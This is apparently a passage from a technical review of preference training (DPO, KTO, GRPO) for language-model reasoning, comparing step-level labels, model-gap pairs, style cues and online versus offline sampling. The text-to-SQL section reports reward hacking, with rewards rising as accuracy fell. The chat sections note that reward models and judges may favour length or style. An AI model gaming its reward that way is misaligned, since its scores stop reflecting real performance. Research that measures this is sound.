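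The theorem is a strong objection to the claim that outcome labels lack the necessary information, but it is a weaker guide to practice. Even if the data needed grows only with the square of the number of steps, a ten-step solution needs a hundred times as much. The theorem also covers only what can be learned from the labels in principle, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement or a badly chosen learning rate. Full-Step-DPO offers some practical support for the objection. Xu and colleagues trained their process reward model by labelling every step of a correct solution 1 and every step of an incorrect solution 0. In one example, the model still scored a sound first step 0.93 and a misguided second step 0.36.

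### Functions as steps in code

Code allows a cleaner test because unit tests can check parts of a solution as well as the whole. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, treat each function in a program as a step. A strong coding model splits a reference solution into functions and writes unit tests for each. The model being trained then fills in the functions, making eight attempts per problem. Each attempt gets one label for the whole program and one for every function with a valid test. The researchers test a function separately by inserting it into the otherwise correct reference program.

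The Step-KTOder method combines a KTO loss on the whole program with a KTO loss on its functions. The table gives results on the two hardest tests.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | KTO | Step-KTOder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
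| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | LiveCodeBench | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 13.5 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 14.2 | 13.8 | 14.2 |

Ordinary DPO came close to the step-labelled method, Step-KTOder. On BigCodeBench Hard, Step-KTOder solved two more of the 148 problems than DPO did with each of the four models. On LiveCodeBench, the two methods tied on two models. Across all seven tests and four models, DPO never lowered a score by more than 0.6 points, whereas in the Eurus experiments it lowered most coding scores by much more. In the Step-KTOder experiments, each model generated its own candidate programs, and the instruction-tuned models had already been trained extensively on code.

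DPO also had less data. It needs a passing and a failing program for the same problem. The KTO methods could also use unpaired programs and, for the Qwen models, 5,018 correct reference programs. The comparison with KTO is fairer because only the function labels differ. Over three training runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, these labels raised the score on BigCodeBench Hard from 11.3% to 12.8% and on LiveCodeBench from 10.9% to 12.3%.

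The function labels are informative. When Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs and replaced only the functions labelled faulty, 75% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions fixed 33%, and replacing functions labelled correct fixed 1%. But training on function labels without the whole-program label gave 10.0% on BigCodeBench Hard, below the 11.5% from training on whole programs with KTO. One reason is that function tests can miss errors. In one failing program, every function passed its tests because the test for the faulty function used only an empty input.

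Much of the benefit seems to come from cases where the two kinds of label disagree, as when a program passes its original tests but contains a function that fails its own tests. Without the labels from these cases, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to 11.5%. The function tests may therefore help by exposing bugs that the original tests missed, as well as by showing which function caused a known failure. This reading is tentative because the methods' scores differ by only a few problems.

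The source of the labels matters too. When GPT-5.4 mini labelled the functions in place of the unit tests, its labels matched the test results on 94% of the faulty functions but only 52% of the correct ones. Training on its labels cut the BigCodeBench Hard score by about a quarter, to below that of KTO without function labels. Step-DPO usually relies on GPT-4 to find the first wrong step in a solution, and if GPT-4 has a similar bias, Step-DPO will penalise correct steps, as whole-solution pairs do.

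## What does a model learn from a pair of reasoning chains?

A model learns whatever distinguishes the chosen chains of thought from the rejected ones across the dataset, and the correctness of the final answer is only one such difference. Most methods so far use correctness as the signal, either for a whole solution or for a single step. DPO can also improve reasoning with chains that nobody has checked, if a stronger model wrote the chosen ones and a weaker model wrote the rejected ones. But the two models' chains also differ in length and formatting, and the trained model may learn those differences instead of better reasoning.

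### Learning from a gap in quality

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue that preference training depends more on the gap in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta, than on how good the responses are. They have a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt and treat the larger model's response as the chosen one, so they need no checker or judge.

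A pair of responses can be useful for DPO even when both are poor. Suppose the chosen responses come from a larger model that checks its arithmetic in 30% of its answers, and the rejected ones from a smaller model that does so in 10%. DPO then makes checking more likely because it is more common in the chosen responses, even if the model in training already checks half of its answers. SFT on the larger model's answers would pull that rate down from 50% towards 30%.

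Geng and colleagues applied the recipe to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model whose developers had used much stronger models to build their own preference data. With chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO gave an average score 0.4 points higher than with the developers' data. With chosen responses from a Llama model of the same size, the GSM8K score rose by 5.5 points, although the Llama model scores lower on GSM8K than Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

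Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested whether this also works for long chains of thought. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, on mathematics problems from a public dataset. One set of pairs matched correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 with incorrect ones. The other matched solutions by s1-7B with solutions by s1-3B, and nobody checked the answers. Both s1 models are much weaker than Nemotron-8B, which solves 61.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 18.5% for s1-7B. SFT on s1-7B's solutions lowered Nemotron's scores, while SFT on R1's solutions raised them. DPO raised them by similar amounts with either set.

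Lee and colleagues always took the rejected chains from s1-3B, but took the chosen chains from six models in turn, up to Nemotron-49B. Scores on code and university-level science questions rose with the strength of the model that wrote the chosen chains. Scores on mathematics barely changed, perhaps because Nemotron-8B was already good at it.

### Right and wrong answers in every combination

To test the effect of correctness directly, Lee and colleagues needed pairs in which both solutions came from the same model. They sampled solutions from Nemotron-4B and built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of a correct or incorrect chosen solution and a correct or incorrect rejected solution. They then trained Nemotron-8B on each set.

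Before training, the model averaged about 71.1% over seven mathematics tests. DPO raised the average for all four pairings of correct and incorrect solutions, even when the incorrect solution was preferred to the correct one. The usual pairing, with a correct solution preferred to an incorrect one, gave the highest average, 73.0%, and pairs of two incorrect solutions gave the lowest, 71.9%. On science questions, the model scored 57.3% and 57.1% with the two sets whose rejected solutions were incorrect, and 56.7% and 56.6% with the two whose rejected solutions were correct. Lee and colleagues take this as a hint that avoiding flawed reasoning transfers better than imitating good reasoning, but the differences are only about half a point.

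They conclude that correctness is part of the signal and that much of the rest is the quality of the reasoning. But the experiment doesn't show that quality plays this role. Incorrect solutions are presumably worse reasoned than correct ones on average, so if the model had learned from the quality gap, training it to prefer the incorrect solutions should have made it worse.

The pairs of two correct solutions are just as puzzling. If the team chose and ordered them at random, the chosen and rejected solutions come from the same distribution and have the same average gradient, so

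$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]=0,$$

and the first update has no preferred direction. Neither correctness nor quality can then explain the gain.

All four runs may have gained from something unrelated to the labels. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which would raise every score a little if they chose it using the same tests. Chance could also account for part of the 1.1-point range, since four of the seven tests used a single sample per problem and two others have only 30 problems. The learning rate was also low, at $5\times10^{-8}$, a hundredth of the rate in the ChainPrune experiments, so even the wrong labels may not have changed the model enough to do much damage.

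### Five qualities of a chain

Lee and colleagues also asked what a gap in quality consists of. They had GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rate each chain from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- Factuality means using the values and conditions in the problem. A solution to the pens problem that charged £3 a pack instead of £2 would lose marks here.
- Strategy coherence means having a sensible overall plan.
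- Step coherence means that each step follows from the one before.
- Computational precision means getting the arithmetic and algebra right, unlike the congruence solution that calculated 30 instead of 15.
- Signal-to-noise means avoiding digressions and repeated work.

The gap in all five qualities tended to widen as the chosen model became stronger. For step coherence, the average gap grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. Lee and colleagues credit these wider gaps for the better science and coding scores. But the five qualities improve together as models get stronger, so a comparison of six models can't show which quality matters, or whether the cause is something else that stronger models do.

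The team ranked 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B solutions by the gap in each quality, then used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on only the top pairs from each ranking. The top 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.0 points on the easier mathematics tests, 2.3 on the harder ones and 0.8 on science questions. Training on the full set raised average accuracy on the harder tests from 56.4% to 60%, above the 56.6% averaged by s1-32B, which wrote the chosen solutions. Training on the top 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of the full set's result.

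Step coherence was the most consistent criterion, usually giving the best score or close to it. But its advantage over strategy coherence can't mean much, because the two criteria shared 87% of their top 1,000 pairs. The experiment also had no comparison with 5,000 random pairs, so it's unclear whether the selection helped or whether any 5,000 pairs would have been enough.

### Why did DPO beat KTO this time?

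In preliminary tests, DPO consistently did better than KTO, so Lee and colleagues used DPO for their later experiments. PORT also found DPO better, but Eurus found KTO better on every version of the data.

One difference from Eurus is that Lee and colleagues weighted chosen and rejected responses equally in KTO, which removed some of its protection against likelihood displacement. They also set $\beta$ to 0.5, compared with 0.1 in Eurus.

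The model and data also differed. Nemotron-8B was already a capable reasoning model, whereas the Eurus models had only just gone through SFT on UltraInteract. The new pairs contained only single attempts at mathematics problems, with no multi-turn exchanges.

The chains were also much longer, so a smaller change in each token's probability was enough to produce a large margin. Once the margin reaches 3, a pair has little further influence on training. At $\beta=0.2$, the value used in these experiments, two 8,000-token chains reach that margin after token probabilities change by an average of only about 0.1%. This may be one reason why the scores moved by only a few points. With effects this small, the ranking of DPO and KTO could easily change with another model or another $\beta$.

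### Olmo 3 Think

A much larger experiment produced bigger gains. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe two open reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained both with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO.

After the SFT stage, further SFT on chains by Qwen3 32B lowered a 7-billion-parameter development model's average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5. Every score fell, even though Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2 on the same tests. The team then paired the same chains with chains by Qwen3 0.6B, which averages 35.1, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO instead. The average rose to 72.9, and the score on AIME 2025 rose from 58.8 to 66.3.

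Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 chains were worse than those the model had already learned from. The prompts may also have contributed. About two-thirds of the SFT examples were mathematics or code, compared with about a fifth of the 200,000 DPO prompts, so further imitation on the DPO prompts may have drawn the model away from reasoning. Yet DPO with the same prompts, about a sixth of which came from the chat dataset UltraFeedback, improved the model's scores on hard mathematics and code.

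The next table shows the released models after each stage. OMEGA is a set of mathematics problems, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and HumanEvalPlus is a coding test.

| Test | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 7B, RL | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | 32B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
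| OMEGA | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

DPO produced 7.3 points of the smaller model's 7.4-point improvement on LiveCodeBench, and most of the larger model's improvement. Reinforcement learning contributed more than DPO on OMEGA and on instruction following, where DPO had lowered the IFEval scores by 2 to 3 points. In Eurus, by contrast, DPO made the Llama model worse at code and better at instruction following.

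The smaller model's MATH score fell from 94.4 to 92.4 after DPO and recovered to 95.1 after reinforcement learning. The fall is probably real, because the 7B figures are averages of three runs and MATH scores typically vary by only about 0.25 points between runs. It's odd that the MATH score fell while scores on the much harder AIME tests rose, but Eurus also lost the most on its easiest problems.

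Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the DPO stage was still worthwhile if reinforcement learning followed. They took the SFT and DPO versions of the 7B model and ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on each.

| Training of the 7B model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
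| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 |

They conclude that the DPO model is the better starting point. Its average was 2.6 points higher before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points higher afterwards. But these are single runs, and a third of the final difference comes from GPQA, a science test with unusually variable scores. On AIME 2025, the DPO model's lead shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8. Longer training might shrink it further, since reinforcement learning on the 32B model was still improving AIME scores after 2,300 steps.

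The DPO model was also more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once in several attempts, a measure known as pass@k. So DPO widened the range of problems the model could solve and made it more consistent on those it already could. The wider range can help reinforcement learning, which learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed. But the chosen chains came from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model, so the new solutions may owe as much to its examples as to the comparison with bad chains.

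### When the gap is mostly style

The same recipe failed in a more recent study, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the preference dataset for an earlier 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, which contained responses from several models, ranked by a judge model. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model, and repeated this with several pairs of models. The original data raised the Olmo model's average over four tests by 4.8 points and its GSM8K score by 6.3. With the new data, the average change was −0.1 points overall and +0.5 on GSM8K. One of the pairs was Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the same as in Olmo 3 but without long chains of thought.

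Their explanation is that with only two models, style gives away which response is the chosen one. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's responses that have some feature, such as bold type, and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it didn't help, would identify the chosen response with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

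Suppose a larger model writes every preferred response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. If the larger model uses bold type in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, choosing the response with bold type, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the preferred response 80% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't help, since the new pairs have the same bias. In a dataset from many models, the cue is weaker because a model that uses more bold type sometimes writes the rejected response. UltraInteract has a similar flaw, because its correct and incorrect solutions came from different models.

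The cues were strong. Qwen3 32B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 81% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. A simple classifier trained only on the formatting of GSM8K answers ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models, and almost always for another. During DPO training, models trained on two-model data gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward about 27 percentage points more often than models trained on the original data, but they did worse on the benchmarks.

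Curci and colleagues did not remove the style cues and retrain, so the evidence that the cues caused the failure is indirect. They also tested a dataset with responses from nine models and no judge. Three of the four models trained on it had average scores 0.4 to 1.2 points higher than with two-model data, and the fourth scored almost the same. All four still scored well below their results with the original data, so variety explains only part of the gap. The judge's rankings or the original responses probably account for much of the rest.

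The study covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters that answer without long reasoning. With long chains, models may learn more than formatting from DPO. Ettinger and colleagues also tuned the amount of DPO data because stopping early was important. For their non-reasoning models, they found that two-model pairs and judged pairs each added something the other lacked.

### Pairs without written reasoning

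If DPO learns from differences in reasoning, it should struggle when the responses contain no reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question about a database into an SQL query. The usual training data contain only the question, a description of the database and the correct query. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on such data, sampled queries from each, ran the queries on the database, and paired those that returned the right result with those that didn't.

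DPO on these pairs lowered accuracy for six of the ten models and raised it slightly for the other four, and the average fell from 58.8% to 58.6%. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write the reasoning leading to each correct query, and repeated SFT and DPO with this reasoning included. Average accuracy after SFT was 59.0%, about the same as before, but DPO now raised it to 61.5%, improving every model. Reasoning written by a much weaker model also worked, so the benefit doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's skill.

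DPO without reasoning was more ineffective than harmful. When the models chose the most probable token at each step, none lost more than 1.3 points, which is about the sampling error on the 1,534 test questions. When they sampled their answers at random, DPO without reasoning raised accuracy for all ten models, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. DPO with reasoning again produced larger gains.

Changing the loss helped much less than changing the data. Liu and colleagues tried other values of $\beta$, an added SFT term and KTO on the original pairs, and none gained as much as 1.5 points. When the pairs included reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 4.2 to 4.5 points at all three values of $\beta$ they tried.

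They trace the failure to reward hacking, in which a model's reward rises while its real performance falls. When trained on queries without reasoning, the Qwen2.5 model gave its own outputs increasingly high implicit rewards, even after its accuracy began to fall. The share of its queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, whereas with reasoning it fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. In one failed query, the model gave a very high reward to a token that never occurred in the training data. This resembles likelihood displacement, with probability moving to text that appears in neither the preferred nor the rejected response.

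Displacement could also explain why reasoning helps. Two queries for the same question may differ only in a column name, and such similar responses are most at risk in Razin and colleagues' theory. Written reasoning adds text where the two responses can differ, and there are many acceptable ways to reason towards the same query. It also spells out decisions that a bare query leaves implicit, such as which intermediate table connects two others. DPO corrected 32% of the errors in joining tables with reasoning and 16% without.

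### Solving more problems or solving them more reliably

Pass^k is stricter than pass@k because it counts a problem as solved only if all $k$ attempts succeed. DPO may improve the two by very different amounts. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in *Sequent-Prover*, when they trained models to check their reasoning with the Z3 solver.

The solver Z3 determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true. To check the pens problem, a model could write down the prices and quantities and add the statement that the total is not £13. If Z3 finds that these statements can't all be true, the total must be £13. The model can call the solver several times and correct its statements before it answers.

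A teacher model generated the training attempts. Ganguly and colleagues kept those with a correct answer and a meaningful solver check, and used them for SFT and as the chosen responses for DPO. The rejected responses were either failed attempts or attempts that reached the right answer with weak support from the solver. Some pairs therefore contain two correct answers and differ only in how well the model verified them.

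The next table gives results on 7,254 problems from 37 test sets, with four attempts at each problem.

| Model | Stage | Average accuracy | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Before | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before | 94.8 | 99.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SFT | 97.2 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | DPO | 97.7 | 99.8 | 93.4 |
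| Qwen3.6-27B | Before | 99.1 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SFT | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | DPO | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement in the two smaller models. On the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO then added 2.5 points to pass^4 but only 0.3 to pass@4. The DPO model solved 25 problems that the SFT model never solved, and failed on 8 that the SFT model had solved at least once. But pass@4 had almost no room to rise, partly because many of the tests are multiple choice, where four guesses often include the right answer.

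Five harder test sets, with 1,000 problems in total, give a fairer comparison. DPO raised the 4B model's pass^4 from 40.9% to 43.9%, but pass@4 rose only from 71.5% to 71.8%, although it had plenty of room to improve. So DPO mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. In Olmo 3, by contrast, the range of solutions widened, and the chosen chains came from a much stronger model than the one being trained.

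When Ganguly and colleagues spent the same amount of computation on more SFT instead of DPO, consistency improved just as much, with pass^4 reaching 44.0%. Pass@4 fell to 70.0%, so DPO may preserve more of the model's range, but the difference is only 18 problems.

DPO improved the quality of the checks more than it improved accuracy. Averaged over the test sets, accuracy rose by only about half a point from SFT to DPO on each of the three models. The share of attempts with both a correct answer and proper support from the solver rose by 3.6 to 5.0 points. In the training pairs where both answers were correct, the two chains differed in this support.

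## Is the weakness in DPO's loss or in training on stored samples?

Most of DPO's disadvantage against online reinforcement learning seems to come from training on stored samples. When researchers kept the DPO loss but generated the responses with a regularly updated copy of the model, DPO matched GRPO on mathematics. The same change helped a great deal in conversation, so the disadvantage of training on stored samples isn't specific to reasoning. Early comparisons changed the loss and the age of the samples together, so they could not separate the two effects.

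### The first comparisons with PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Full-Step-DPO, compared DPO with PPO on dialogue and competition programming in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* For programming, they fine-tuned Code Llama models and used APPS and CodeContests, two sets of problems with unit tests. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, so it needed no reward model.

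The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the 34-billion-parameter model. On APPS the model had five attempts at each problem. On CodeContests it wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on stored pairs | – | – | – | 0.0 |
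| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After DPO on stored pairs, the model solved no CodeContests problems, and many of its programs were meaningless. Iterative DPO, in which the model wrote new programs for each round, also scored below SFT on all four tests.

PPO and DPO differed in more than their loss, so the loss alone may not explain these results. The stored CodeContests pairs came with the dataset, so the model being trained had written neither program. On APPS, the model often failed to write a correct program in five samples, and the team then used the dataset's solution as the chosen response. On the hardest problems, the model had therefore written only the rejected program, much as in UltraInteract. PPO also made 16 passes over the problems. DPO made one, because more training had lowered its scores.

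PPO needed careful tuning too. With a batch size of 64 and none of the team's three improvements, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, about half as many as iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the trained one raised this to 44.4%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than SFT.

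Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to the mismatch between the stored responses and the model's own. On APPS, DPO solved 12.8% of problems when the 13-billion-parameter model had first gone through SFT, and 0.24% when it had not. SFT made much less difference to PPO, which solved 15.1% with it and 13.8% without. In a dialogue experiment on safety, SFT on safe responses before DPO raised the share of safe replies from 55.4% to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO then raised it to 99.9%, level with PPO, although PPO's replies were more helpful.

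They also prove that every policy PPO can find minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises it. Their example is the three-answer case described earlier, in which DPO can move probability to an answer that is absent from the data. The example relies on a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models do not assign in practice, but responses with a tiny reference probability present a similar risk. PPO samples from the current model and applies a KL penalty to those samples, so it is more likely to catch such a shift.

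On ordinary dialogue the gap was smaller. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO's replies won on 42 of 100 queries and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compared the methods across many preference datasets and tests, also found small gaps, with PPO ahead by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. But in that study too, PPO trained on responses from the current model and DPO on a fixed set.

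### One loss at several refresh rates

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the samples' age. The researchers used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to generate responses and one to train. The generating copy received the trained copy's weights after every update in online DPO, every 10 or 100 updates in the semi-online versions on mathematics, and never in offline DPO. With batches of 64, 100 updates cover about 6,400 problems.

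The team trained on about 261,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, all with answers that a program could check. For DPO, they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. The next table shows accuracy averaged over 50 sampled solutions to each problem. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
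| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improved every score, but it gained only about half as much as online DPO, with 6.3 points against 11.3 on Math500 and 2.5 against 5.7 on the NuminaMath test set. The differences between the last four rows are small and change direction from test to test, so there is no sign here that GRPO's loss is better than DPO's, or that refreshing after every update is better than refreshing after every 100. Training on samples from a slightly older model seems to do little harm, but using samples from the original model for a whole run limits the gain.

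The semi-online and online DPO runs refreshed the reference model along with the copy that generated samples, but the offline run kept its original reference model, which weakens the mathematical comparison. Refreshing the reference model lets the trained model move further from its starting point, so some of the gain may come from a looser constraint instead of newer samples.

The chat experiment doesn't have this problem, because every run kept the same reference model. The team trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge and a correction for length, the starting model scored 27.3%. The score rose to 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with refreshing every 10 updates, 83.1% with online DPO, and 75.2% with GRPO.

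Offline DPO again achieved about half of the possible gain. Its reputation in conversation rests largely on improvements over SFT, and here it also improved on the starting model in mathematics. It loses about as much from using old samples in mathematics as in conversation. The chat figures may overstate the benefit of online training, though, because the reward model and the judge could both give higher scores to certain styles, which a program that checks final answers would not do, and online training has more opportunity to exploit this.

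Fresh samples didn't make chat training transfer to mathematics. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0% and the AMC23 score from 23.7% to 15.0%. Qu and colleagues found that offline DPO on UltraFeedback improved mathematical performance, but their models had much less prior training for it to undo. When chat training followed mathematical training, the Math500 score fell to 33.3%. Mixing chat and mathematical prompts in each batch largely avoided this loss and gave a Math500 score of 57.3%.

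### Why DPO and GRPO agree on fresh samples

Fresh samples correct an error that stored pairs can't. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, training on one stored pair left the correct answer with a probability of 0.40, the rejected answer A with 0.05 and another wrong answer, B, with 0.55. More training on the same pair would never penalise B. If the model generated a new wrong answer at this point, it would be B 92% of the time, since $0.55/(0.55+0.05)\approx0.92$. The next update would then lower B's probability.

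A calculation also suggests why the two losses gave similar results. Let $p$ be the model's probability of solving a problem. If the pairs are random samples from the model, the expected difference between the chosen and rejected gradients is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$, as shown earlier for the first DPO update. Refreshing the copy that generates the pairs makes them random samples from the current model again. Refreshing the reference model too returns all margins to zero, so every pair again has the same weight.

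Suppose the model generates $N$ solutions to the problem. They produce a pair only if at least one is correct and at least one is incorrect, which has probability $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. Right after a refresh, the expected DPO update is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{1-p^N-(1-p)^N}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p.$$

The version of GRPO in this experiment subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its expected update, apart from the KL penalty, is proportional to $\nabla p$. With $N=2$, the fraction in the DPO formula equals 2 for every $p$, so the two methods have the same expected update up to a constant. With $N=8$, the fraction is 4.0 for a problem the model solves half the time and 6.3 for one it solves 10% of the time, so DPO gives somewhat more weight to hard problems. In both methods, the update for each problem points towards a higher success rate.

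Further changes to the loss made little difference. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one was not noticeably better than using a single random pair, and adding the GRPO loss to DPO did not noticeably help either. A likelihood term had raised GSM8K accuracy by 11 points in Pang and colleagues' first round, but it did not help in online or semi-online training. The researchers attribute this to the chosen solutions' probabilities not falling much in the first place. Likelihood displacement may therefore matter less when the samples come from a recent version of the model.

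### How online training fails

Online DPO can still fail. In mathematics, when the researchers kept the reference model fixed, response length collapsed and the validation score fell. At the start of training, the model's short solutions were more often correct than its long ones, so chosen responses tended to be shorter. An unstable run could exaggerate this tendency until the solutions became far too brief. Refreshing the reference model prevented the collapse, but it is unclear why, since refreshing also weakens the tie to the original model, which wrote solutions of normal length.

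Chat had the opposite problem. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, so the model's replies grew longer. To counter this, the team chose the checkpoint with the highest reward after adjusting for length.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also dropped sharply in the semi-online and online runs on mathematics, under both DPO and GRPO. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same solution each time, so fewer problems have both a correct and an incorrect solution. Adding a reward for high entropy did not reliably solve this. Entropy fell less in chat, perhaps because the rewards there are graded instead of binary.

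DPO runs also often diverged suddenly. The team traced this to Adam, the standard optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients plus a small constant. When the gradients are close to zero and the constant is tiny, Adam still takes steps of normal size that may be mostly noise. Raising the constant from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ made training on mathematics more stable.

### When checking is easier than writing

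The benefit of fresh samples is harder to explain when a learned reward model labels them. If that reward model was trained on the same stored preferences as offline DPO, its labels add no new information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy in an ideal case, where the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and training solves each stage exactly.

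They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of small open models. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same preference pairs. For online training, the current model generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. Both versions used the DPO loss, with the same settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the lead was about the same with smaller shares of the preference data.

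Easier optimisation from extra samples doesn't explain the gain from online training, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. A mismatch between the stored summaries and the model can't fully explain it either. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO model when the team rebuilt the preference data entirely from the SFT model's own summaries.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can judge well using a fairly simple rule, which takes fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO also learns a reward, but it has to express it as a sum of token log-probabilities, which amounts to learning what to write at every point. In the experiments, DPO's implicit reward ranked unseen pairs less accurately than a separate reward model trained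 on the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy also did about as well as larger ones at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging them was a simple task.

If this account is right, online training should stop helping when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and a round of online training improved the offline DPO model by at most about one point. In the second, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. To predict that score, a judge has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can write it out. Online training did not improve the model in this case.

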